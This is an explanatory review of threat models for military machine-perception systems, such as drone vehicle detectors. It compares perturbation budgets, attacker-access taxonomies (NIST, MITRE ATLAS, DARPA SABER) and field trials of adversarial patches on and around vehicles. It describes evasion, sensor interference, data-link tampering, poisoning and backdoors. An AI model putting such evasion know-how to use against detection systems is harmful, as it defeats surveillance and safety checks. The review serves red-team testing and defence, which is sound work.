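# Threat models for military machine perception, sorted by what an attacker controls

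## The perception chain and the usual limit on the attacker

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find and name objects in the output of cameras, radars and other sensors, and an opponent can try to make these models fail. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, traces the deep-learning field's interest in such inputs to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that they could make neural networks consistently mislabel ordinary photographs with changes too small for people to see.

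Most later studies kept the design of that experiment. They start from an image that the model handles correctly and limit how far the attacker may change its pixels. This limit is called the perturbation budget. An opponent in the field faces other limits, which depend on what he can reach: the paint on a vehicle, the ground around it, the camera, the radio link, or the model's training data.

### From the vehicle to the reviewer

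In a hypothetical example, a surveillance drone films a road. A model detects vehicles in the video and passes each detection to a human reviewer, who confirms or rejects it. The perception chain is the path from the vehicle to the reviewer's decision.

The perception chain starts with the target and the scene. The target is the vehicle, including its shape, its paint and anything its crew has fixed to it. The scene is everything else in view, such as the road, shadows, trees and other vehicles. Light from both travels up to the drone. The drone's operators choose its height and angle, so they control how many pixels the vehicle fills, and the vehicle's crew does not.

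The camera's lens focuses the light on a chip, and electronics turn the chip's signal into numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The sensor channel is the physical path by which energy enters a sensor and becomes a measurement. Light aimed into the lens from a hillside enters the perception chain through this channel, although it comes from neither the vehicle nor the road.

The data link comes next. If the model runs in a ground station, the link carries video to it, and someone who breaks into the link could alter the model's input. If the model runs on board, the link carries detections, perhaps with a small picture of each, and the intruder could alter the model's output.

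Other software resizes each frame before the model receives it. The model returns boxes around suspected vehicles, each with a class and a confidence score, and the system drops the boxes that score too low. The model's output depends on the images it was trained on and on the file of numerical weights that training produced. Both existed months before the flight, and many people may have handled them, so the chain also includes that earlier office work.

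In this design, the reviewer sees only what the model passes on. The reviewer can reject a false alarm, though doing so takes some attention, but cannot catch a vehicle that the model failed to report.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes the goals, knowledge, capabilities and budget of the attacker a system is tested against. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) use the first three terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*. Budget here means the attacker's money, time and skilled people, not the perturbation budget.

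The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts the goals of attacks on predictive models into three kinds: breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity so that it gives outputs that suit the attacker, and extracting private information. The crew of a truck under the drone wants the second, and more exactly it wants evasion, which means making the system miss a target that is there. (NIST uses "evasion" more widely, for attacks that change a deployed model's inputs so as to change its predictions.)

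An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker knows nothing of its internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. If the attacker cannot do that, the model is a hidden box. The truck's crew probably faces a hidden box, since they cannot see what a hostile drone detects.

Capability is what the attacker can change. NIST lists six capabilities, including control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of "testing data", meaning the inputs to a finished model. The last category covers attackers as different as a crew that paints physical objects and an intruder who alters the video on its way to the model.

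A threat model for the drone with all four parts filled in might read as follows. A crew wants the model to miss its truck. The crew knows only that some neural network processes the video. It can paint, cover or move the truck but cannot touch anything else in the chain. It has two days and the contents of a hardware shop. With this threat model, a tester can set up a trial against that crew and identify which results from the research literature do not apply to it.

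### The standard perturbation game

The research literature mostly tests against somebody else. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined papers that propose defences against adversarial examples and found one common set of rules in well over fifty of them. The attacker receives an image x, drawn from the test data, together with its true label y. The attacker then looks for a change d, one number for each number in the image, that solves this problem:

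maximise Loss(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the true label. The norm ‖d‖ is a single number for the size of the change d, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. An attacker with white-box knowledge can compute how the loss responds to each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly to raise it, reduce the change if it exceeds the budget, and repeat. The tester runs such an attack on many images and reports the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of images it still labels correctly.

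These rules are still in use. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) defines x as a clean input that the model classifies correctly, and caps both the average size of the change and its size at each position in the image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four existing classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to resist attacks with a budget of 4/255.

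A budget means nothing until someone picks the norm, and there are several in use:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A cap on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, provided that none moves far.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images: square every change, add the squares, take the square root. A few large changes can cost as much as many small ones.
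- The L0 norm counts how many pixels have changed and ignores by how much.

### One image, two attackers

A 224 by 224 image, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 50,176 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by up to eight steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 8/255 as the benchmark setting for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small pictures, and 4/255 for ImageNet, so eight steps is a large budget for an image of this size.

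The attacker may use those eight steps on all 50,176 pixels at once, including those that show the road, the trees and a field far from the truck. Someone who can touch only the truck cannot do this, because making small changes across the whole frame requires access further along the chain, at the camera or after it.

Suppose the attacker has a sticker instead. It appears in the image as a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, or 2,500, which is about 5% of the total, and the rest stay unchanged. Where a white part of the sticker covers something black, the values rise by 255 steps, almost 32 times the budget. The table compares the two changes on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), assuming that the patch changes each value it covers by 0.5.

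| Change to the image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps on every value | 0.031 | 12.2 | 50,176 |
| 50 by 50 patch | 0.5 | 43.3 | 2,500 |

The patch is about sixteen times as large a change as the faint noise by the L-infinity norm, but about a twentieth of the size by the L0 norm. Their L1 norms, which add up all the changes, are fairly close, at roughly 4,700 for the noise and 3,750 for the patch. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) point out in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that an L1 budget limits how much an image changes but not how the change is distributed. When they also capped the change to each single value, at 32/255 or less, L1 attacks on standard models kept a median 97% of their success, so those attacks hardly needed the large local changes that make up a sticker.

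Stickers of this size do cause errors, at least in digital tests. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a recognition model err. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made patches into ImageNet photographs. One 50 by 50 pixel patch, placed at random positions, fooled the standard classifier ResNet-50 on 39% of the images it had labelled correctly. The patches came from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) and had been computed on three other networks, so making them required no access to ResNet-50's internals.

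Kimhi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, a defence in which developers add attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. The same patch fooled this model 36% of the time, three points less often than the undefended model. The defence helped more against a 25 by 25 version of the patch, cutting the rate from 19% to 11%. The comparison is weaker because the paper does not give the norm or budget of the adversarial training. It also has no trial with a blank square, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the object.

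### Why researchers keep the budget

One resulting complaint is that a perturbation budget misdescribes an attacker like the truck's crew, because it allows changes to pixels the crew could never alter and excludes the crude local change the crew could make in an afternoon. A good score under the budget is then weak evidence that the drone will find the truck. Gilmer and colleagues, who prefer to describe attackers by the inputs available to them, looked for a real product or service in which the attacker had to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

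Researchers still have reasons to use norms, and the first is that the rules are clear. Scoring an attack requires the right answer for the altered image, and asking people to label every image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow explains that if the budget for changes is small enough, the altered image can keep the original's label. The L-infinity norm works well here because it stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels and, for example, redrawing a handwritten 3 as an 8. Goodfellow calls the exercise a toy game that is useful for basic research but is not a model of real-world security.

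Norms also make scores comparable. Bunzel could compare 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, because all the models in a given track had faced the same kind of attack at the same budget. The best model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack. Patch attacks can also produce comparable scores, since *ImageNet-Patch* applies its patches to the same 5,000 test images that RobustBench uses.

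A precise budget sometimes makes it possible to prove that no permitted change will alter the model's answer. Such proof is harder to get without one, because nobody has a comparable formula for "anything a crew could do with paint". NIST counts these certified and formal methods among the most promising defences, but notes that they reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. The adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison score on average 8.5 percentage points lower on ordinary images than undefended models of the same architecture. A drone's developers would face a roughly similar loss whether or not the budget resembled the attacker they face.

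### The RAND scenario

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the American research organisation RAND, applies the complaint to military sensors. In its scenario, Red hides a valuable asset from the US Department of Defense, called Blue. Blue searches with electro-optical (EO) cameras; synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image by combining radar pulses along the sensor's path; and signals intelligence, the interception of transmissions. Models process the three feeds, a fusion system weighs their detections against each other, and people review the positive ones.

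The study acknowledges several limits. It examined only hiding and left decoys and false alarms for later work. It assumed that Red must alter physical objects or Red's own transmissions, on the grounds that an intruder inside Blue's networks could launch more destructive attacks anyway. Yet many of its experiments inserted the attack digitally and gave Red full knowledge of the model, which it describes as the best case for Red. It also tested only a few of the possible combinations of model and attack.

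An attack that fails under such favourable conditions is therefore stronger evidence than one that succeeds. Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion is that these attacks pose less risk to the Department than academic research implies. This conclusion applies to attempts to hide an object and leaves open what Red could do by filling Blue's screens with false objects.

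## Ways of classifying attackers by access

In the drone example, the truck's crew can paint the truck, and an intruder on the radio link can rewrite the video. A perturbation budget describes both as a change of a certain size. Researchers and US government bodies have published several other schemes for classifying attackers, but their criteria differ, and some group the ability to change a system with the ability to study it.

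### Control, knowledge, goal and cost

An attacker controls a part of the perception chain if he can change it. For example, he can repaint the truck, shine extra light into the lens, replace numbers on the link or swap a label in the training data. The change need not be precise. A crew that throws a tarpaulin over its truck controls the truck's appearance, even if nobody in the crew can predict how the tarpaulin will affect the model's output.

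Knowledge is what the attacker can find out about the chain without changing it. A spy who copies the model weights without altering the original knows the model completely but controls no part of it, so on the next flight the same view of the road will still produce the same boxes. An attacker who watches the video on the data link also gains only knowledge, unless they can replace frames, which is a form of control.

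Knowledge of the model makes an attacker's control more useful. With a copy of the model's weights, an engineer can compute an adversarial patch for a truck instead of guessing at a pattern, but someone who can reach the truck still has to attach it.

Queries are harder to classify as knowledge or control, because an attacker who queries a model also supplies its input. If he sends pictures to a copy of a drone's model, he gains information without changing anything in the drone's perception chain, so the query counts as knowledge. If he drives a truck past the real drone to see whether it reacts, he uses his control of the target, the truck, to gain knowledge, and a threat model should list both the control and the knowledge.

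What an attacker controls is separate from the attacker's goal and resources. The same paint can hide a truck or make it look like a bus. Two crews may both control the surface of a truck, but one with a paint factory and a year will probably get different results from one with a hardware shop and two days.

### What the altered input has to look like

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by action space, the set of inputs or changes available to them. They distinguish five action spaces by whether the attacker can choose the starting input and what must still be true of the result. The civilian examples in the table come from their paper, and the military ones are invented.

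| Action space | What the attacker may do | Civilian example | Invented military illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change an input he did not choose, so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original | None found | An intruder alters a stored satellite image, and analysts who know the original must notice nothing |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change an input he did not choose in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter | A crew repaints and covers the one missile launcher it has, which must remain that launcher |
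| Non-suspicious input | Produce any input that looks real to a person | A banned person walks past cameras and guards in disguise | A hostile team drives up to a guarded gate in any vehicle that looks ordinary |
| Content-constrained input | Produce any input that carries the required content | A spammer gets some version of an advertisement through a filter | A force must bring a launcher into range, and can choose which launcher, which road and what cover |
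| Unconstrained input | Produce anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises faces | A force fills a field with any objects that set off false alarms in an unsupervised system |

The five spaces are only partly nested. The unconstrained space contains all the others, and every indistinguishable change also preserves the content. But a content-preserving change can look very odd (Gilmer and colleagues mention video pirates who film a television screen), and an innocent-looking input may lack the content the attacker needs.

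If one attacker can do everything another can and more, a defence should never score better against the stronger attacker. Testers can use this rule to check their results. Gilmer and colleagues call a better score against the stronger attacker hardness inversion, and treat it as evidence that the evaluation was incomplete, for example because the attack algorithm got stuck.

The table has an empty cell because, as of 2018, they had not found a compelling case that required indistinguishability. In many of their examples, the attacker would benefit from a subtle change, since he could deny the attack more easily or use it for longer before anyone noticed. But he could also make a more visible change or start from a different input.

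The satellite example is not compelling either. If the analysts kept a copy of the original image, a computer can compare the two files and find a change of any size. If they did not, the intruder needs only an image that looks genuine. Similarly, the truck's original paint matters only to an opponent who has an earlier picture of the same truck.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence that held within a perturbation budget would hold against attackers with a wider choice of actions. They used a defended model for handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its budget, an L-infinity norm of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit readable. It reduced the model's robustness to 0%. A simpler attack, with no access to the model's weights or training data, drew a straight line across the image and found an error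 after a median of six queries.

Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised, because the developers had built the defence only for changes within the budget. Digits are far simpler than aerial video, so the figures do not carry over to drones. But they show that a defence can work against every change within its budget and still fail against larger changes that leave the content obvious to any person.

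For military use, this classification leaves out where the attacker intervenes. Gilmer and colleagues treat the limits of the physical world as a "somewhat orthogonal" matter. Their phone thief has to present a physical face to a camera, but they still class his action space as unconstrained. The truck's crew and the intruder on the link could both work under the content-preserving rule, even though the crew would be painting a physical object and the intruder would be altering data.

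### Where attacks on vehicles enter

Reviews of attacks on self-driving cars sort them by where the attacker acts. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of review), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 53 papers and split the means of attack into a physical layer and a cyber layer. Physical-layer attacks tamper with what the sensors take in, while cyber-layer attacks require access to the system's computers or to the place where developers build it.

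The physical layer has two parts. Physical-world attacks change the surroundings through one of three properties of an object:

- Texture is the look of a surface. Attackers in these studies changed it with stickers, posters and camouflage, and also with projectors and digital billboards.
- Shape includes 3D-printed objects and altered traffic cones.
- Position is where an object stands. In one study a drone held a board at a chosen point in the air, and a detector based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, then missed the vehicle ahead.

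Sensor attacks exploit the way a particular sensor works. Shen and colleagues list false lidar, radar and GPS signals, laser or infrared light sent into a camera, and sound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser. They also count a translucent film with coloured spots as a sensor attack, because the attacker sticks it on the lens. The cyber layer contains malware, other software compromises and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, added to a model by training or editing, that a chosen trigger sets off.

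Physical-world means account for 63.0% of the attacks, sensor means for 27.8% and cyber means for 11.1%. (The shares total slightly more than 100%, presumably because some attacks use more than one means.) Texture alone accounts for half. Shen and colleagues suggest that texture is popular because it is the most direct physical version of the pixel changes researchers already knew. The counts therefore reflect what researchers found convenient and are poor evidence of what an enemy would choose.

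In this scheme, texture covers stop signs, road surfaces, clothes and other vehicles. A military scheme needs to separate the target from the scene, because the difference matters more when an army wants to hide something. A crew always has access to its own truck, but the ground around the truck may belong to someone else, or the crew may leave that ground an hour later.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. They recognise two attack surfaces, the physical world and the sensor, but no cyber surface. They classify poisoning, which means changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants, separately, by the stage at which an attack interferes with processing. In that classification, 41 studies cover attacks on the raw input, seven on the processing and six on the fusion of several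 sensors, with some studies in more than one group. Khan and colleagues left out drones because they often have very different sensors and software, so the counts are a weak guide to aerial surveillance.

The closest match to the needs of a military tester is Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. They kept only studies in which an error by the model led to a failure of the whole vehicle, such as a crash. That left 21 studies, 18 on cars and three on drones. They name four capabilities:

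- Environmental manipulation means changing the surroundings, for instance by placing objects on the road.
- Sensor interference includes pointing a laser at a sensor.
- Software interference covers alterations inside the system, including those by an intruder who sits between two components and changes what passes.
- Model manipulation includes adding a backdoor through the training data.

They also divide attackers into outsiders, who can reach only the environment and the sensors, and insiders, who can directly alter the model's input or training data. Ten of the studies they list assume an outsider who changes the environment, and two assume an outsider who interferes with sensors. Six assume an insider who alters the input, and three assume an insider who alters the training data, with one study in both insider groups.

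Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider outside attacks the easiest to mount because they need the fewest permissions. However, most of the attacks they reviewed, including those that only change the environment, assume white-box knowledge of the model. They think this makes the attacks less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker can build a close substitute. Because an attack can require little access but detailed knowledge of the model, a single scale from weak to strong cannot represent both. Shen and colleagues also record knowledge separately, and 66.7% of the attacks in their review assume a white-box attacker.

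Sorting attacks this way can be uncertain. Both 2026 reviews appear to include the same attack, in which Ma and colleagues slowed a car's tracking software by making it process false boxes. Khan and colleagues cite it as a physical-world attack, while Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify it as an attack by an insider who alters the model's input. Reviewers on the second team had major disagreements about 20 or so of the 228 entries in their classification table and minor ones about roughly 80, which they settled in weekly meetings. At first, they had the most trouble classifying the attacker's knowledge, because many papers never stated their threat model and the reviewers had to infer it from the algorithm.

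### Eight entry points in a military system

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or in physical settings far more orderly than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in practice in operational settings.

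The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented a diagram of an example battlefield system. It runs from several sensors through data storage and model training to the model in operation, and it marks eight places where an attacker could act:

1. Manipulate the environment so as to poison the training data.
2. Manipulate the sensors directly.
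3. Corrupt the feed from the sensors to the data store.
4. Enter the database and poison the data there.
5. Manipulate the model itself.
6. Degrade the inference feed, the data stream of the model in operation.
7. Probe the model to extract information about it or to recreate its training data.
8. Add a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch to degrade performance in operation.

The list covers both development and operation, while the vehicle reviews do so only in part. Attackers at points 1, 4 and 5 may finish their work long before the system first flies. Unlike the other points, point 7 lets the attacker learn something without changing anything, so it belongs with knowledge. Point 8 combines two attacks that require different access. An adversarial patch can work against a model that nobody has tampered with, but a trigger works only if someone has already planted a backdoor.

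Bastian also sorts the attacker's means into four groups: physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. Electronic warfare is the use of radio waves and other electromagnetic energy to disrupt or deceive equipment. The groups are useful for staffing a red team, because each calls for different specialists, but they do not identify which part of a system is attacked. For example, electronic warfare includes using a radio transmitter to disturb either a radar receiver or the link that carries the radar's data. An attack can also belong to two groups, as a printed patch does, because it takes adversarial AI to compute and physical work to put in place. According to Bastian, nobody had yet combined all four groups in the way that testing a whole system requires.

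SABER covers cyber and electronic attacks that make the AI fail, but not those with ordinary effects. As a hypothetical example, malware that edits a drone's video until the model misses a truck would be in scope, while malware that switches off the motors would not. A perception threat model can use the same boundary, since analyzing an attack that grounds the drone doesn't require explaining how a model sees.

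### Two general catalogues

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It thus separates control from knowledge, at least in principle. It lists six capabilities for predictive models: training data control, model control, testing data control, source code control, query access and label limit. Label limit refers to whether an attacker who changes training examples can also change their labels. Query access mainly gives the attacker knowledge, while the other five capabilities concern control or a restriction on it.

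None of the six categories is specific to physical objects. Testing data control covers both the crew's paint and the intruder's altered video, and it would also cover a laser aimed at the lens. Such broad categories are reasonable in a document meant for every industry, because some systems, such as a bank's fraud detector, have no lens, but a military tester has to add divisions that separate these attacks.

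The taxonomy's index is of less help, because it groups attacks mostly by the property they violate. In the part on predictive models, model poisoning, NIST's term for tampering with the model, appears under three headings: availability, integrity and supply chain. One capability can serve several goals, so an index arranged by goal has to repeat it. (NIST noted an error on the first page of this index in June 2025, so details may change.)

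MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim at one step of an intrusion. Version 2026.07 lists 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. *ATLAS* defines the AI Model Access tactic to cover levels of access from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical environment where the model's data is collected.

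Three of the techniques for gaining access show how much this covers:

- MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* is complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters and the classes it recognises. The attacker can take a copy away and prepare his attack offline, where the defender will hardly notice. This is knowledge, despite the name.
- MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* is access to wherever the system collects its data, which lets an attacker influence the model by changing what it receives. This is control, and it covers the target, the scene and arguably the sensor.
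- MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* is legitimate access to the interface through which software submits inputs to a model. An attacker can use it to learn about the model, to try out an attack or to deliver one, so it may give knowledge, control or both.

The mixture suits MITRE's purpose of following an intruder step by step, since intruders often gather information before they change anything. But "the attacker has model access" could describe a spy who has stolen the model file or a farmer who can hide an object under a tarpaulin, and the two need different tests.

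### Six access classes and a sorting rule

A scheme for military perception can take its points of entry from the vehicle reviews and SABER, and follow NIST in treating the attacker's knowledge separately. It groups attacks into six access classes by where they enter the perception chain: target, scene, sensor channel, data link, training data and model. The first three mean the same as in the drone example. The data link, which in that example was a radio link, here includes any connection that carries sensor data or model outputs between parts of the system, even inside a single computer. Training data include the labels as well as the examples, and the model includes the software that runs it as well as the weights file.

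The attacker's knowledge of the model forms a second axis, from hidden-box to white-box, and each attack has a position on both axes. A crew that paints its truck by guesswork has target control and hidden-box knowledge. If the crew uses a pattern computed from stolen weights, it still has target control but has white-box knowledge. The theft does not move the attack into the model class, because the thief did not change the model.

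An attack belongs to the part of the chain where the attacker acts first in time. The effects of that action further along the chain do not change the attack's class. Every successful attack on a model's input ends in a wrong output, so sorting by effect would put nearly all attacks in one class.

Under this rule, a projector aimed at the road acts on the scene, but one aimed into the lens acts on the sensor channel. A coloured film on the lens also belongs to the sensor channel, even if an intruder on the link could produce the same pixels. A net fixed to the truck is part of the target, while a net strung between two trees is part of the scene.

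The classification is less obvious for SABER's first entry point. Suppose an attacker parks oddly painted vehicles where he knows the opponent is collecting training images. This corrupts the training data, but the attacker has touched only objects in front of a camera, so restricting access to the database would not have stopped him. Under the rule, the attack belongs under the target or the scene, depending on what he painted, with poisoning recorded as the effect.

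In most backdoor attacks, someone alters the training data or the model, and months later someone shows the trigger to the sensor. The first action determines the attack's class, but the threat model must also list control of the target or scene, because the attack fails without it. The rule can't be used to decide which review was right about the attack by Ma and colleagues until someone specifies how the attacker introduces the false boxes. Using an object on the road would make it a scene attack, and using malware between the camera and the model would make it an attack on the data link.

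Under this rule, two attacks that give the model the same input can fall into different classes, which is inconvenient for a developer who only wants to know whether the model resists them. The scheme also has no class for attacks that work through people, such as bribing a reviewer, but personnel security already deals with those.

The table compares the published schemes with the six classes and the knowledge axis. None of the sources uses these exact classes, so the placements involve some judgement. Gilmer and colleagues' scheme has no column because its action spaces describe what an input may look like and could apply in several rows.

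| Access class | Shen and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Bastian, entry points | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Object texture, shape | Physical world | Environmental manipulation | 1, 8 | Testing data control | Physical Environment Access |
| Scene | Object texture, shape, position | Physical world | Environmental manipulation | 1, 8 | Testing data control | Physical Environment Access |
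| Sensor channel | Sensor attacks | Sensor | Sensor interference | 2 | Testing data control | Physical Environment Access, arguably |
| Data link | Malware and software compromise | No surface | Software interference | 3, 6 | Testing data control | Initial Access (a foothold in the system) |
| Training data | Backdoor | No surface; poisoning counts as a processing-level attack | Model manipulation | 4 | Training data control, label limit | Persistence (includes poisoned data) |
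| Model | Backdoor | No surface | Model manipulation | 5 | Model control, source code control | Persistence (includes altered models) |
| Knowledge (second axis) | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's knowledge, of the model and of the system | 7 | Attacker knowledge, query access | Full AI Model Access, AI Model Inference API Access |

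## Control of the target and of the scene around it

An attacker controls the target if he can alter the object the system should recognise. He can paint it, attach an adversarial patch, change its outline with panels, heat or cool its surface, or add metal that changes how it reflects radar. He controls the scene if he can alter what surrounds that object, for example by placing other objects near it, parking a decoy, releasing smoke, covering the ground or changing the lighting.

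In both cases, the opponent chooses the sensor's angle, range, resolution and timing, though the attacker can influence them a little. A truck in a narrow valley is visible from fewer directions than one in an open field, and a crew that knows a satellite's orbit can stay under cover while it passes. But Zhang and colleagues dismissed hiding a vehicle from radar behind a mountain or a large building, because the attacker cannot choose the direction from which the opponent's radar observes it.

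### Why distance matters

Seen from straight above, an object s metres wide covers about this many pixels from side to side:

n = f × s / h

Here h is the camera's height in metres and f is its focal length in pixels, which measures how strongly it magnifies. The attacker chooses s, and the opponent chooses f and h. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a camera with an f of about 711, close to that of a common commercial drone. To this camera, a decal 2 metres wide appears about 36 pixels wide from 40 metres up and about 12 pixels wide from 120 metres. Their decals had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so from 40 metres each pixel blends about seven cells in each direction, and the finest detail disappears.

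Designers of patches try to allow for unknown views by computing one pattern for many of them:

minimise over p: the average of Score(p, v) over many views v

In this formula, p is the pattern, v is a view with its own distance, angle and brightness, and Score is the model's confidence that the target is there. In the standard perturbation game, the attacker alters one image he already has, but a crew has to commit to a pattern before it knows what image the drone will take.

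### The Jeep trial

Zhang and colleagues field-tested such patterns in a study published in 2022. They drove a Jeep Wrangler, standing in for Red's valuable asset, around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep with and without printed patches, from heights of 0 to 400 feet. The team attached one or more patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, so the trial involved both target and scene. They do not separate the two placements when discussing the results.

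Three detection models processed the video. The team had trained one on xView (a public collection of satellite images), one on Cars Overhead With Context (a collection of aerial images of cars), and one on RAND's own images of Humvees (military utility vehicles). Together, the models were meant to cover the different sizes at which the Jeep would appear. The team kept the patches printable and made one patch robust to changes of scale.

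When the team inserted the patches digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches had much less effect. Without patches, every model put a box around the Jeep in most frames, although none had a class for Jeeps and the xView model often called it a building. The printed patches gave the models trouble placing the box, but only when the drone was below roughly 100 feet. Above that height, the camera could no longer show the patterns clearly.

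Even below that height, the effect could be modest. In the 100-foot examples that Zhang and colleagues published, the Humvee and xView models split the Jeep into two objects. This is an error, but it hardly counts as evasion, because a reviewer who received either box would be looking at the Jeep.

The conditions mostly favoured the attacker, who had white-box knowledge of all three models, two of which were not designed for desert scenes. The trial used one vehicle at one site, and the discussion doesn't give detection rates by altitude, so the 100-foot figure is approximate. It is also specific to that camera and those patches. By the formula above, doubling either the patch width or the camera's focal length would double the height at which the pattern covers a given number of pixels.

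Zhang and colleagues argue that, at realistic distances, Red might have to print or paint patches at least as large as football fields. They use about 250 km as a plausible distance, and seem to hold the camera's magnification fixed. But a sensor that can recognise a vehicle from 250 km has to capture it in a useful number of pixels, and a patch on the vehicle's roof would occupy some of them.

The trial supports the narrower conclusion that the models could still find the Jeep at sizes where the pattern had already blurred. Zhang and colleagues recommend that defenders exploit this by rescaling the images, running separate models for different scales and combining their outputs.

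They also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still leave one correct detection in every hundred frames, or one every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, which they consider enough for software to build a track of the vehicle. The average is right, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the patch's failures probably come in clusters. A vehicle could then stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds and afterwards be detected repeatedly for a while.

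### Patches on the roof and on the ground

An earlier trial found that printed patches could work from more than 100 feet. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested two designs against a YOLOv3 car detector. One was a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, which requires control of the target. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. This requires control of the scene only, since a driver can drive into the pattern.

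The team filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres (131 feet) above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres (197 feet) above a car park. They measured the objectness score, which is the model's confidence that a box contains any object. The table gives the average fall in this score with digitally inserted patterns, then the share of the score that remained with printed patches.

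| Placement | Digital fall, computed pattern | Digital fall, random pattern | Score remaining, printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71% | 29% | 20–34% |
| Ground, side street | 81% | 22% | 43% and 75% |
| Roof, car park | 88% | 51% | 21%, 51% and 75% |

A car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.2 if it kept 25% of its score, well below the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used for ordinary detections. If it kept 75%, it would score about 0.7 and the model would still report it. So the printed patches could probably hide some of the cars much of the time, but could not reliably hide others.

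The ground strips did better than the roof patches in digital tests, but the roof patches did better outdoors. For the stationary white car in the sun, 29% of the score remained with a roof patch and 75% with the strips. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) suggests that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the relation between a car and the strips around it, while a roof patch moves with the car.

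Du and colleagues computed their patches from photographs taken at the same two sites and from the same heights as the later videos. Their attacker could not move the camera but knew in advance where it would be. RAND's Red lacked this advantage against a drone that ranged from ground level to 400 feet. This difference, together with the different cameras and patches, may explain why Du's patches still worked at 197 feet while RAND's failed above about 100.

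The outdoor figures also compare patched cars with bare ones. Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, and these lowered the score by 22% to 51%. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore come from covering part of the car with paper.

### What a random pattern can do

Woo and Lee ran new digital tests of the same designs, and reported the results in mean average precision (mAP) as well. This is a common score for object detectors. The tester first decides which boxes are correct. A box usually counts if it overlaps the real object by enough and carries the right class. Two quantities follow:

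- Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the real objects that the model has found.

Lowering the confidence threshold for boxes raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but usually lowers precision because the model returns more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off. Suppose an image contains two trucks and the model returns three boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the model finds the first truck and 0.67 when it finds the second, because two of its three boxes are then right. The two trucks count equally, so the average precision is the mean of these values, about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

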